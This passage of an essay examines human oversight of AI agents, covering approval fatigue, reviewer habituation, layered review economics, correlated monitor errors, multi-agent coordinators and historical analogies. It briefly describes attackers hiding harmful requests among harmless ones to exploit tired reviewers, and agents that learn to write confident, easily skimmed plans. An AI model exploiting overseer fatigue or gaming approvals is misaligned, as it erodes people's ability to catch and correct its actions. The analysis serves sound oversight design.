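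Some people avoid the prompts altogether. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with file-handling agents, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The collection includes only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how risky automatic approval is, but it suggests that people choose it because they face hundreds of prompts per session, many of them uninformative.

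Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. The study warns vendors not to treat repeated approval as a sign that a user wants the decision automated, because the approval may only reflect habit or fatigue.

### Code reviewers who approve more over time

Habits can also form over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

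| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Only 52% of reviewers became more approving from the first half of their reviews to the second, while 28% became less approving and the rest did not change.

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains the rising approval, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But people usually have less to say about a change they approve, so comments would fall as approval rose even if everyone read as carefully as before. The agents were also improving during 2025. Reviewers did not become more lenient towards people's work in the same projects (its approval rate fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June), but we would expect the same contrast if only the agents'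 code had improved. The researchers had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved.

They also found the median time from opening a request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes the time a request sat unread, so it can't show whether people read faster or slower. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which uses the same collection of pull requests, puts the rise in approval at a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small. It suggests that any matching change in the wording of reviewers' comments may be too small for simple word-based measures to detect.

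*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports a fall in human comments per thousand lines of code in open-source AI projects, and says this suggests reduced attention. The rate would also fall if agents wrote longer code and reviewers made the same number of comments.

### A model of an overseer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, an independent researcher's paper, models the trade-off from the refund example in more detail. A guard gives each action by a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends those above a threshold to a human reviewer. After $\ell$ reviews, the chance that the reviewer recognises a dangerous action is

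$$q(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\big)$$

where $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further one, and from the 65th onwards catches only one dangerous action in five.

Turan applied this to 125 actions he had labelled by hand, 83 of them dangerous enough to need a person's approval or an outright block. Some dangerous actions get through because the guard never sends them to the reviewer, and others because the reviewer is too tired to recognise them. As the guard sends more actions, the first kind of miss becomes rarer and the second more common, so the harm prevented rises and then falls.

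| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent at the best setting | Danger that gets through at the best setting | Danger that gets through if every action goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, as in the refund example, the benefit of sending fewer actions to review depends on a guard that can tell risky actions from safe ones. Even the most tired reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, while an action that skips review has no chance of being caught, so if the guard chose actions at random, sending more would always catch more on average. Sending more does harm only when the additional actions are mostly safe and tire the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives.

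With the refund desk's 1,000 actions and a capacity of 25, the formula estimates that the supervisor catches about 1.2 harmful actions per day if he is sent every action, and 2.2 if he is sent only the riskiest tenth and it contains four of the five harmful actions. Turan also simulates an attacker who exploits fatigue by hiding a harmful request among many harmless ones.

Turan says the inverted U follows from the fatigue he assumed and is not a finding about people. He says a human study should fit the curve to real reviewers, and that even a small pilot would help. The curve's starting point may need the most correction, because Anthropic's testers caught 17% early in their sessions, less than Turan's reviewer catches when exhausted. The model also leaves out any recovery during breaks.

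A human study would also have to settle what counts as a dangerous action. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 actions safe, while the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. Turan wants people to repeat this test, because some apparent misses may be disagreements about how much risk is acceptable.

### Losing the skill to oversee

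Rest may cure fatigue, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents also slowly weakens people's skills. The paper builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared when they have to step in.

The argument is that an agent's overseer can recognise a bad action only by knowing the work and keeping track of what the agent has done so far. People maintain that knowledge by doing the work, but the agent now does it, and the person is left approving requests that rarely demand much thought. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, a tired person's click counts as a success, and the agents may learn to write plans that sound confident and are easy to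 skim.

Most of their evidence for the loss of skill comes from other technology:

- **AI agents.** In interviews and observations of agent use, experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.
- **Other AI tools.** They cite a study of endoscopists who had used AI to help find abnormalities, and another that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.
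- **Older automation.** Besides Bainbridge, they cite a 1995 experiment on people who had to take over from automated systems, and later work on boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles.

People in the agent studies took shortcuts, but they could have done so without losing any skill. One of the 12 AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty", but a single self-report can't show how common this is. The evidence that skill matters to oversight is stronger, since advanced programmers in the same team's experiment fixed far more hidden defects than beginners did. Overseers who lose skill will probably catch less, but no one has yet measured how quickly people who supervise agents lose it.

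In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that even users whose skills haven't faded can't intervene usefully unless they know what an agent can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Builders tend to supply a pause button or an approval prompt instead, because those are easier to make than a usable account of the agent's work. Passi and Singh also expect reliable agents to be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, since people grow complacent when failures are rare. Passi also co-wrote the previous paper, so the two papers are not independent.

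One of their examples shows how much reading a proper check can require. Five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. Reading those messages at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, so one person could check about 16 such answers in an eight-hour day.

Checking only the answer takes much less time but can miss a bad method. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. It used the speed of one fly instead, and the result fell within the accepted range only because that fly happened to move at about the average speed. The researchers found this by reading through the agent's steps.

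### Whether breaks, rotation and better displays can help

Optimists reply that organizations can preserve attention by changing the overseer's job, and laboratory research gives this some support. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call, or telling people how they were doing reduced or eliminated the decline in detection, but urging them to be especially attentive made no difference. Klein and Feltmate describe another early experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. If the same holds for approvals, scheduling breaks would help the shop more than reminding its supervisor to be careful.

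With sampling, the supervisor reads fewer requests, but the rest go through unread. A random sample is a poor way to stop individual harmful actions, as the example showed, but the supervisor can use it to estimate how often they occur. Rotation may reduce fatigue and help reviewers keep their skills. Yu and colleagues recommend it so that no single reviewer handles too many agent requests, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people also alternate between working with and without AI. The refund supervisor could settle some cases himself each week, which would keep him in practice but leave him less time for approvals.

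Better displays have shown weaker results so far. The specification display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested did not clearly make people more accurate. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* wanted to see what an agent had accessed, but also described giving up on reviewing such information because there was too much of it. Mitchell and colleagues say better tools are necessary, but argue that explanations help only if someone has the attention to read them.

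They also propose planting known errors, as airports do when they add images of weapons to baggage X-rays. To measure its supervisor's capacity, the shop could plant one harmful refund request early in the day and one late, make sure no money would move if he approved them, and record which ones he stopped. About 15 working days would usually be enough to detect a fall in his catch rate from 80% to 30%. Detecting a fall as small as the one among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%, would take about 105 days.

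He should know that the shop plants requests, though not which ones. Telling him afterwards what he missed would also give him the kind of feedback that helped in Mackworth's experiments. But planted requests make harmful ones more common, and that alone may lead him to read more carefully. If the shop stopped planting them after the test, it could no longer assume that he was catching as large a share.

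## Deciding whether a second or third layer is worth having

A shop whose supervisor misses many bad refunds may consider having a second person check the refunds he approves. The standard analysis of this choice is Sah and Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares two ways of arranging fallible people who accept or reject projects. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if everyone approves it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough. If the individuals judge equally well in both, the hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than the polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

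### What each extra layer stops

Suppose the refund desk's agents propose 1,000 refunds, 900 good and 100 bad. Each layer passes 95% of good refunds and 30% of bad ones, and the layers make their mistakes independently. A refund goes out only if every layer approves it. A bad refund costs the shop €200, blocking a good one costs €20 in complaints, and reading a request costs €1 (two minutes at €30 an hour).

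| Layer | Refunds it reads | Bad ones stopped | Good ones stopped | Net value of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 70 | 45 | €12,100 |
| Second | 885 | 21 | 43 | €2,460 |
| Third | 821 | 6 | 41 | −€370 |

The third reviewer is as accurate as the first, but few bad refunds are left to catch, while most of the good ones can still be blocked by mistake. The number of good refunds lost for each bad one stopped rises from 0.6 at the first layer to 2.0 at the second and 6.4 at the third, a factor of 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, each time. At these prices the shop should stop at two layers. A third would break even only if a bad refund cost about €260.

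Each layer also adds delay. At 24 requests an hour, a request waits eight minutes for the first reviewer and would wait about five more for a second, plus reading time.

The example treats every stop as final. If a reviewer corrects a refund instead of blocking it, or the customer can appeal, a mistaken stop does less harm and more layers can be worth adding. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out the best size for such organizations when each further evaluation has a cost.

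### A second hurdle or a second chance

The shop could also send the second reviewer the 115 refunds that the first one rejected. At the same rates, the second reviewer would approve 43 good refunds and 21 bad ones. When the second reviewer instead checks the refunds that the first one approved, they stop 43 good refunds and 21 bad ones. The numbers match because, in either role, the second reviewer changes the outcome only when the two disagree.

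The shop therefore has to decide what to do with a request that gets one yes and one no. If both reviewers read everything, they would disagree about 86 good refunds and 42 bad ones. Leaving reading costs aside, the shop should pay these refunds if paying a bad one costs less than about twice as much as blocking a good one, and refuse them otherwise. The second chance has lower reading costs because it takes 115 readings instead of 885.

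With three reviewers, the shop can also decide by majority vote. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) gives a rule that a committee of any size should accept a project once enough members approve it to make its expected value positive. The 1,000 refunds would divide as follows.

| Approvals from three reviewers | Good refunds | Bad refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 772 | 3 |
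| 2 | 122 | 19 |
| 1 | 6 | 44 |
| 0 | 0 | 34 |

If approval from two of three reviewers is enough, the shop pays 893 good refunds and 22 bad ones, which is better on both counts than the 855 good and 30 bad that a single reviewer passes. The first two reviewers read every request and the third reads only the 128 on which they disagree, for a total of 2,128 readings. Requiring approval from two reviewers in succession takes 1,885. That stricter rule is still better when a bad refund costs €200, but the majority rule is better if a bad refund costs less than about €110.

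These comparisons keep each reviewer's standard fixed. In a 1985 version of their article, Sah and Stiglitz show that reviewers in a hierarchy should typically be more lenient than reviewers in a polyarchy, because someone else rechecks what they approve. Under the usual bell-curve model of such judgments, a reviewer who passes 95% of good refunds and 30% of bad ones could relax his standard to pass 98% of good refunds and 45% of bad ones. Two lenient layers would then let through 864 good refunds and 20 bad ones, again better on both counts than one strict layer.

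Unlike a lenient reviewer, one who reads less closely because a colleague will check again passes more bad refunds without passing more good ones. If both reviewers do this, and each passes more than 55% of bad refunds, together they let through more of them than a single careful reviewer would.

Successive approvals are especially likely to block unusual proposals. Sah conjectures that people often reject very good projects when the projects are unfamiliar. His examples include Black and Scholes's 1973 paper on pricing financial derivatives, which two journals rejected before one of them accepted it. If each layer passes 60% of good but unusual proposals, three layers pass about 22%. When the refund agent wants to alert the warehouse to a faulty kettle, one approval may be enough, since a mistaken alert does little harm.

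### When both layers miss the same errors

The table of layers also depends on reviewers' mistakes being independent, but two people who read the same order record may both believe a forged delivery photo.

Suppose 20 of the 100 bad refunds rest on forgeries that no reviewer can recognise, and each reviewer passes one in eight of the other 80. A single reviewer still passes 30 bad refunds, but the second layer stops only nine of them instead of 21, and a third would stop one more. If the reviewers' mistakes about good refunds are still independent, the second layer still blocks 43 good ones, and its net value falls from €2,460 to €10. A second reviewer who made exactly the same mistakes as the first would stop no additional refunds, good or bad, and would only add reading and delay.

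This matters most for AI overseers, because adding another costs so little. Two monitors that use the same model, prompt and records will probably miss many of the same problems. A second reviewer adds more by checking a different source, such as the courier's own tracking data.

The shop can measure how much the reviewers' mistakes overlap by giving both the same 100 requests that it knows are bad, without telling either what the other decided. If each lets 30 through and their mistakes are independent, both would let through about nine of the same requests. In the forgery example, both would let through about 21.

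### Double-checking medication

Hospitals have much more experience with second checks than companies that run AI agents do. Many require two nurses to verify certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two.

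The second check was associated with 29% fewer errors, far less than the 70% that the second layer stops in the refund example. That is about one fewer error for every 1,160 medications. If each check took a minute, avoiding one error would take about 19 hours of a second nurse's time, which could be worthwhile for a lethal drug but not for a mild one. The researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

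Later evidence hasn't settled the question. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, but the figure is based on only 11 omissions among 260 checked prescriptions. It also describes a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration*, probably referring to the same review, reports the conclusion as "not an effective intervention", which is a stronger claim. Most of the studies under review didn't define an independent check or record whether nurses carried one out, so they can't show how well independent checks work.

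Many second checks probably aren't independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses follow or skip the procedure, distinguishes independent verification from "primed" checks, in which one nurse confirms what the other has already said. A signature on the form doesn't show which kind of check took place. The obstacles listed in the review include interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a free colleague, and a belief that the check is unnecessary. According to the survey of oncology nurses, double-checking can also spread responsibility so that neither person feels fully answerable.

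Even when two people check, they may leave out most of the steps. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with deliberate errors, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% did any other item. Only 55% noticed a documented allergy, and 60% noticed that the names on the patient's wristband and electronic record didn't match. Staff might be more careful with a real patient, but they may also be busier.

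One remedy is to reserve second checks for the most dangerous drugs, so that nurses have time to do them properly. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, provides only weak evidence against this. Units that double-checked only the preparation of high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked the preparation of every drug. But units with no second check were not clearly worse than those that checked everything. Making some checks is unlikely to be more dangerous than making none, so the units probably differed in other ways, such as how ill their patients were or how readily they reported mistakes.

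The refund desk's software should therefore hide the supervisor's figure until the second reviewer has worked out the amount from the order and the policy. If she sees his approved €80 first and only has to confirm it, her check is primed by his answer.

### Instructions that pass through several levels

Layers can also distort what the people at the top want. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) supposed that each subordinate carries out only a fraction $\alpha$ of a superior's intentions. If $\alpha$ is the same at every level, $\alpha^n$ of the original intention survives after $n$ levels. At 90% per level, that leaves 73% after three levels, 59% after five and 31% after 11. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses Williamson's model to simulate organizations with three to 11 levels, and explores whether mentoring or stronger ties between adjacent levels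 would reduce the loss.

This picture doesn't fit the refund desk's overseers very well. The agent, the monitor, the supervisor and the compliance officer each read the returns policy directly. Any of them may misread it, but adding an overseer doesn't add another retelling between the policy and the agent.

Williamson's loss can still occur wherever one layer rewrites something for the next. A coordinating agent may split a long request into short assignments for other agents and leave out a condition. The compliance officer may tell the supervisor to be careful with gift cards, and the supervisor may then tell the agent to refuse them. Information can also get lost on its way up if the officer reads only the supervisor's summaries. Attaching the original text to every message largely solves these problems, unless that text never stated what the shop wanted.

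### Teams of agents under a coordinator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled test of AI hierarchies. It covers 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, with the same tools and prompts and roughly the same total computing for single agents and teams. In one structure, several agents worked separately and software joined their answers without checking them. In another, a coordinator divided the task, checked the other agents' work and combined it. The table gives average success rates in percent. Three of the figures for unchecked teams were converted from reported percentage changes.

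| Tasks | One agent | Team without checks | Team with coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Programming issues | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Compared with the team without checks, the coordinator improved results on five of the six task sets. Compared with one agent working alone, it clearly helped only with financial analysis. A coordinator can therefore look useful mainly because it repairs problems that come from splitting up the work. (The programming and command-line figures are less certain than the rest, because each combination covered only 20 tasks.)

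These hierarchies coordinate work as well as oversee it, and in financial analysis much of the gain came from dividing the work. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. A team without checks scored 20 points higher than a single agent, and a team with a coordinator scored 28 points higher. The coordinator also assigned the work, so the extra eight points don't measure the effect of oversight alone.

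In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before, and there was little work to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and the inventory to another. The agent that did the crafting could have done the task alone, because the lookup took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory.

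The coordinator reduced some kinds of error. Agents working alone contradicted themselves in 12% to 19% of cases and failed to use earlier information in 16% to 25%. With a coordinator, these rates were 9% and 8%. The drop in omissions counts against a simple version of Williamson's argument, since passing work through another agent reduced them overall. The coordinated agents also made a new kind of error, misreading each other's messages or getting in each other's way, but in only 1.8% of cases.

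Making fewer of these errors didn't lead to more successes overall because coordination used so much of the fixed computing budget. A coordinated team averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, so each agent on the team had less computing left for the task itself. A company willing to pay for more computing might see better results.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The study also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams without checks and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator, but these factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not how often teams failed.

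The study also suggests that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This matches the earlier finding that strong agents have more successes to lose, and the rule correctly predicted 94% of the cases in the programming and command-line sets. But the exact threshold is uncertain, because its term in the statistical model becomes only suggestive after correction for the number of effects tested. There are also exceptions in both directions. Teams whose members debated each other scored 66% on office work, where single agents scored 63%. The coordinator made results worse on command-line tasks, even though single agents were well below the threshold there.

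Mixing models, which could reduce shared blind spots, didn't help coordinated teams either. In a small trial on web research, mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams of only the stronger model. But the trial combined strong models with weak ones, so it provides little evidence about two equally capable overseers with different weaknesses. In all three model families, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one, which is a reason to consider a better agent before adding a better overseer.

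Evidence on team size is harder to apply to oversight. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens (the units of text that models process) per agent when they had around eight agents. Beyond that size, coordination overhead grew. Total token use rose with team size throughout. Low token use per agent doesn't show that eight agents do the job better than four, or that an agent should have eight overseers.

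### When a team needs a supervisor

Those experiments compare a few fixed designs. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, asks more generally when a supervising agent is worth its cost. He uses an economic model in which a designer rewards worker agents according to a noisy measure of the team's output:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i + \varepsilon, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon) = \frac{G(n)\,\sigma^2}{m}$$

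Here $e_i$ is the effort of worker $i$, $\sigma^2$ is the basic noise in the measurement, and $G(n)$ makes larger teams harder to measure. The supervisor spends effort $m$ to reduce the noise. Without a supervisor, a fixed monitoring system does the measuring, and the variance is $G(n)\sigma^2$.

For a team of fixed size, Ray finds that a supervisor is worth having when measurements of output are moderately noisy. If output is easy to measure, the fixed system is good enough, and if it is very hard to measure, the supervisor costs too much for what they add. At the refund desk, this would mean using a simple rule to check whether the amount matches the receipt, and a supervisor to judge whether a customer's story is plausible.

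A supervisor also makes larger teams workable. In the version of the model where noise grows with the square of the team's size, hiring a supervisor is worthwhile only if the best team with one is more than twice as large as the best team without one. Ray also finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers. This result is about how to pair supervisors and workers of differing quality, so it doesn't contradict the trial with mixed models, which compared ways of staffing a single team.

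The model is theoretical, uses no data from real agents, and leaves out much of what an approval gate does. Its supervisor measures work more accurately but never blocks payments, so it can't stop a bad one or raise a false alarm. Its workers choose how hard to try, respond to rewards and dislike risk. The refund agent doesn't obviously do any of these, so the result about moderate noise is more useful here than the pay formulas.

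### Testing the extra layer

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) points out that we can compare two designs that differ by one agent by considering only the extra agent's effect. The same approach works for an extra layer. As long as the supervisor works as before, a second approval gate changes outcomes only through the requests it stops. In the example, it stops 64 of the 1,000 refunds, 21 of which are bad.

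The shop could ask someone who works in neither layer to judge whether those 64 stops were right. At the example's prices, the second layer pays for itself if more than about 15% of its stops are right. If the judge finds that 21 of the 64 were right, the true share probably lies between 22% and 45%. That whole range is above 15%, so one batch would be enough to decide. Counting only the stops that customers successfully dispute would miss many wrong ones, because many people with a valid claim will give up.

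But the supervisor may work differently once he knows that someone will check after him. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that evidence from components tested separately may not hold for the assembled system. The shop should therefore plant bad requests before and after it adds the second layer, and compare how many the supervisor catches. If his catch rate fell from 70% to below about 30%, the second layer would cost more than it saved, even if the new reviewer performed as well as expected.

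## When the overseer's priorities differ from the task

An overseer can do her job well and still make an agent worse at its task if her job is to protect something else. The refund desk's compliance officer, who is responsible for fraud and consumer law, has so far only read closed cases on Fridays. Suppose the shop now lets her block refunds before they are paid.

### Two prices for the same risk

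A customer wants a refund for a toaster but has lost the receipt. Refunding her is worth €10 to the desk in avoided complaints and future business. It also carries two units of risk, each a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fraud case. The manager who runs the desk thinks a fraud case costs the shop €3,000, so he prices each unit at €3. The officer thinks it costs €8,000, so she prices each unit at €8. The refund is therefore worth 10 − 2 × 3 = +€4 to the manager and 10 − 2 × 8 = −€6 to the officer.

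He would pay the refund, but she would veto it. Her veto lowers the desk's performance on any measure that counts satisfied customers, but it is an error only if her figure for the cost of fraud is wrong. The refund breaks even at €5 a unit, so the veto is right if a fraud case costs more than €5,000. If the shop can't tell whose figure is right, it should accept the veto if it thinks hers has more than a 40% chance of being right, because the veto saves €6 if she is right and loses €4 if he is.

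They could also disagree about the amount of risk. If the officer accepted €3 a unit but thought the refund carried four units, she would still block it. The shop can settle that dispute by counting how often refunds without receipts have led to fraud. A dispute about the price per unit is harder to settle, partly because the manager mostly sees the complaints and the officer mostly sees the fraud cases.

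The two prices lead to different decisions only for some actions:

| Action | Value to the desk (€) | Units of risk | Worth at €3 a unit | Worth at €8 a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a faulty kettle | 10 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Send a goodwill voucher | 6 | 1 | +3 | −2 |
| Refund without a receipt | 10 | 2 | +4 | −6 |
| Refund to a different card | 10 | 4 | −2 | −22 |

If the officer blocks one voucher and one refund without a receipt, the desk loses €16 of value and avoids three units of risk, which is about €5.33 lost per unit of risk avoided. With rough estimates of value and risk, the shop can calculate this figure from a log of her vetoes and compare it with the cost of past fraud cases.

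A paired test will nearly always count against this officer. Of 1,000 refunds without a receipt, about 998 would have caused no trouble, so blocking them counts as a false alarm. On average, she has to block 500 refunds, at a cost of €5,000, to prevent one fraud case. If the shop pays 500 such refunds as a test, there is a 37% chance that no fraud case follows, and her veto would then appear to cost money without preventing any fraud.

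### One agent, several principals

The refund agent now has to satisfy two people who want different things. Economists call this common agency. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) study several parties, called principals, who separately try to influence one agent whose choice affects them all. Sometimes the principals appoint the agent, as when competing manufacturers use the same sales broker. In other cases the decision already belongs to the agent, and each principal has some power to influence it. One of their examples is a brand manager who reports to the heads of both marketing and finance, each with some control over her pay.

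In the model, no principal can see what the agent does, so each offers payments that depend on the results. The agent cares only about the total, so each principal can cancel out the others' offers and substitute a different total. The offers stop changing only when no principal gains by changing the total.

Bernheim and Whinston show that the principals together pay the minimum needed to get the agent to take the action it ends up taking, but that action may be the wrong one. They are sure to get the best action if, by cooperating, they could have got it at the same cost as if they could watch the agent. If being unable to watch the agent would cause a loss even with full cooperation, a lack of coordination generally makes the loss larger.

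Avinash Dixit's lecture notes *Incentives for Effort* (2009) work through a simple case in which each principal cares about a different result. The agent dislikes both effort and risk, and luck affects the results. The total bonus for each unit of a result is

$$s_{\text{joint}} = \frac{p}{1+\alpha v k}, \qquad s_{\text{separate}} = \frac{p}{1+n\,\alpha v k}$$

where $p$ is what the unit is worth to the principal who wants it, $\alpha$ is the agent's dislike of risk, $v$ is the variance due to luck, $k$ is how quickly effort becomes unpleasant, and $n$ is the number of principals.

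If $\alpha v k = 1$, two principals who set the bonuses together offer the agent half of each unit's value. If they act separately, the agent gets a third, and with five separate principals it gets a sixth. With two separate principals, each offers two-thirds of its value for the result it wants, which is more than the joint bonus, but the other penalises the agent by one-third for the same result. The penalty discourages work that benefits only the other principal, and an agent who works less will accept a lower fixed salary. In this model, the principals can restore the joint bonus without cooperating if neither may reward or penalise the result the other cares about.

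Having several principals doesn't always weaken incentives. In *Common Agency, Organizational Design and the Hold-Up Problem*, Carrasco (2010) models a firm with two public projects. In his model, the firm has stronger incentives to cut costs when each project has its own regulator than when one regulator oversees both, because the two regulators compete for the firm's effort. He also cites a model in which two principals with large biases offset each other. In *Common Agency and Coordination*, Dixit, Grossman and Helpman prove that principals with complete information can reach an efficient outcome even when they act separately.

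The way principals cancel each other out is relevant to the refund agent, although the bonus formula, like Ray's pay formulas, doesn't fit it. Suppose the manager and the officer each enter a price of risk from 0 to 10 in the agent's settings, and the agent uses the average. The manager wants €3 and the officer €8. If the officer enters 8, the manager enters 0 to pull the average down, and she then raises hers to 10. The agent ends up using €5, which neither of them thinks is right. The shop's policy therefore depends on the scale's upper limit, since with a limit of 20 the officer would have entered 16 and got her €8.

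Written instructions can escalate in the same way. The manager tells the agent to be generous, the officer tells it to refuse whenever in doubt, and the manager then tells it to doubt customers less. The agent has to choose between these instructions and may choose inconsistently. The manager and officer could avoid this by agreeing on a single price.

### Dual command in the Red Army

The Soviet Red Army went further and gave overseers with political priorities an equal share of command. In the civil war that followed the 1917 revolution, the army relied partly on officers from the old regime, and political commissars served beside them. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942) traced the system to "a certain distrust" of these commanders, some of whom did not believe Soviet power would last.

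The Soviet government dropped and restored the commissar system more than once. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet repealed the 1937 statute on commissars in *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940), then brought commissars back in *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941), less than four weeks after Germany invaded.

| Date | Change | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 1940 | Deputy commanders for political affairs replace commissars | Commissars have done their basic work and commanders have grown stronger |
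| July 1941 | Commissars return | War has made commanders' work harder, and political workers must share military responsibility |
| October 1942 | Political deputies replace commissars again | Commanders have proved their loyalty and skill in battle |

Under the 1941 order, a commissar represented the Party and the government and was responsible for all military tasks "equally with the commander". He had to help the commander and strengthen his authority, but also keep "rigid control" over whether the unit carried out the high command's orders. Time's *No More Commissars* reported that after the 1942 reform, officers no longer had to consult a political collaborator before making a decision. This suggests that dual command had worked much like an approval gate.

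The official reasons don't show how well the commissar system worked. The government cited the war both when it restored the commissars and when it removed them, and a government announcing a reform would rather credit its officers than admit a mistake. The 1942 decree comes closest to criticism, warning that keeping commissars "can become a drag" on the administration of troops. *The Change Of Seasons*, a chapter in a US Army history of the war, says the decree attributed no harmful effects to the commissars. The decree describes no past harm, but the chapter's quotation from it leaves out the warning.

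### What single command changed

The reform did not fully remove political oversight of commanders. According to *The Change Of Seasons*, a commander could now make and carry out military decisions at his own discretion, and the political deputy served under him. But the deputy could still report on the commander's performance through a separate channel. In armies and fronts (groups of armies), political deputies also kept their seats on the military councils. They could no longer countermand orders, but many had connections that a commander could not safely ignore.

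The political overseer could therefore no longer hold up a decision, but could still report on it afterwards. The equivalent at the refund desk would be to remove the officer's veto and have her go back to reading closed cases on Fridays.

Commanders may well have decided faster once they could decide alone, but *The Change Of Seasons* does not measure speed or initiative before and after the reform. *Of Horses and Men* describes how, long before the reform, Mikhail Tukhachevskii, then head of the army's headquarters, complained that commanders on manoeuvres in 1926 took decisions "extremely slowly" and rarely showed initiative. The army also lacked suitable means of command and control, so his complaint isn't evidence that commissars caused the delays.

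A story from General Rokossovskiy's memoirs better shows what divided authority could do. Stalin had dismissed the commander of a front, who protested that a representative of the high command had interfered with his orders, held conferences when it was time to act, and given contradictory instructions. Stalin asked whether he had a telephone, then told him that his real offence was not daring to use it to complain. The representative was not a commissar, but one would expect the same problems from dual command. The commander also took the blame for decisions he had not made alone.

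### Other reasons the army did better

It is hard to tell how much single command contributed to the Soviet victory at Stalingrad, because much else had changed by the time the counteroffensive began, about six weeks after the October decree. Stalin had sent his two best generals, Zhukov and Vasilevskiy, to take charge at Stalingrad in early September, and he was promoting younger commanders who understood modern warfare. Soviet factories reportedly built 24,446 tanks in 1942, more than three times as many as in 1941 and about four times as many as Germany built. By November the army had 6.5 million troops in the field, against about 4 million German troops.

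Some of the other reforms could have sped up command by themselves. Since late 1941, armies had often grouped several divisions under the headquarters of one of them, whose staff then had to direct both their own division and the whole group. In 1942 the army set up 28 rifle corps headquarters to direct these groups instead.

The decree and these reforms may also share a cause, since a leadership that had come to trust its officers would both remove the commissars and give commanders more freedom in other ways. The army's results also did not closely track its command system. It fought under dual command both in the defeats of late 1941 and in the winter offensive that followed.

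### What the commissars were for

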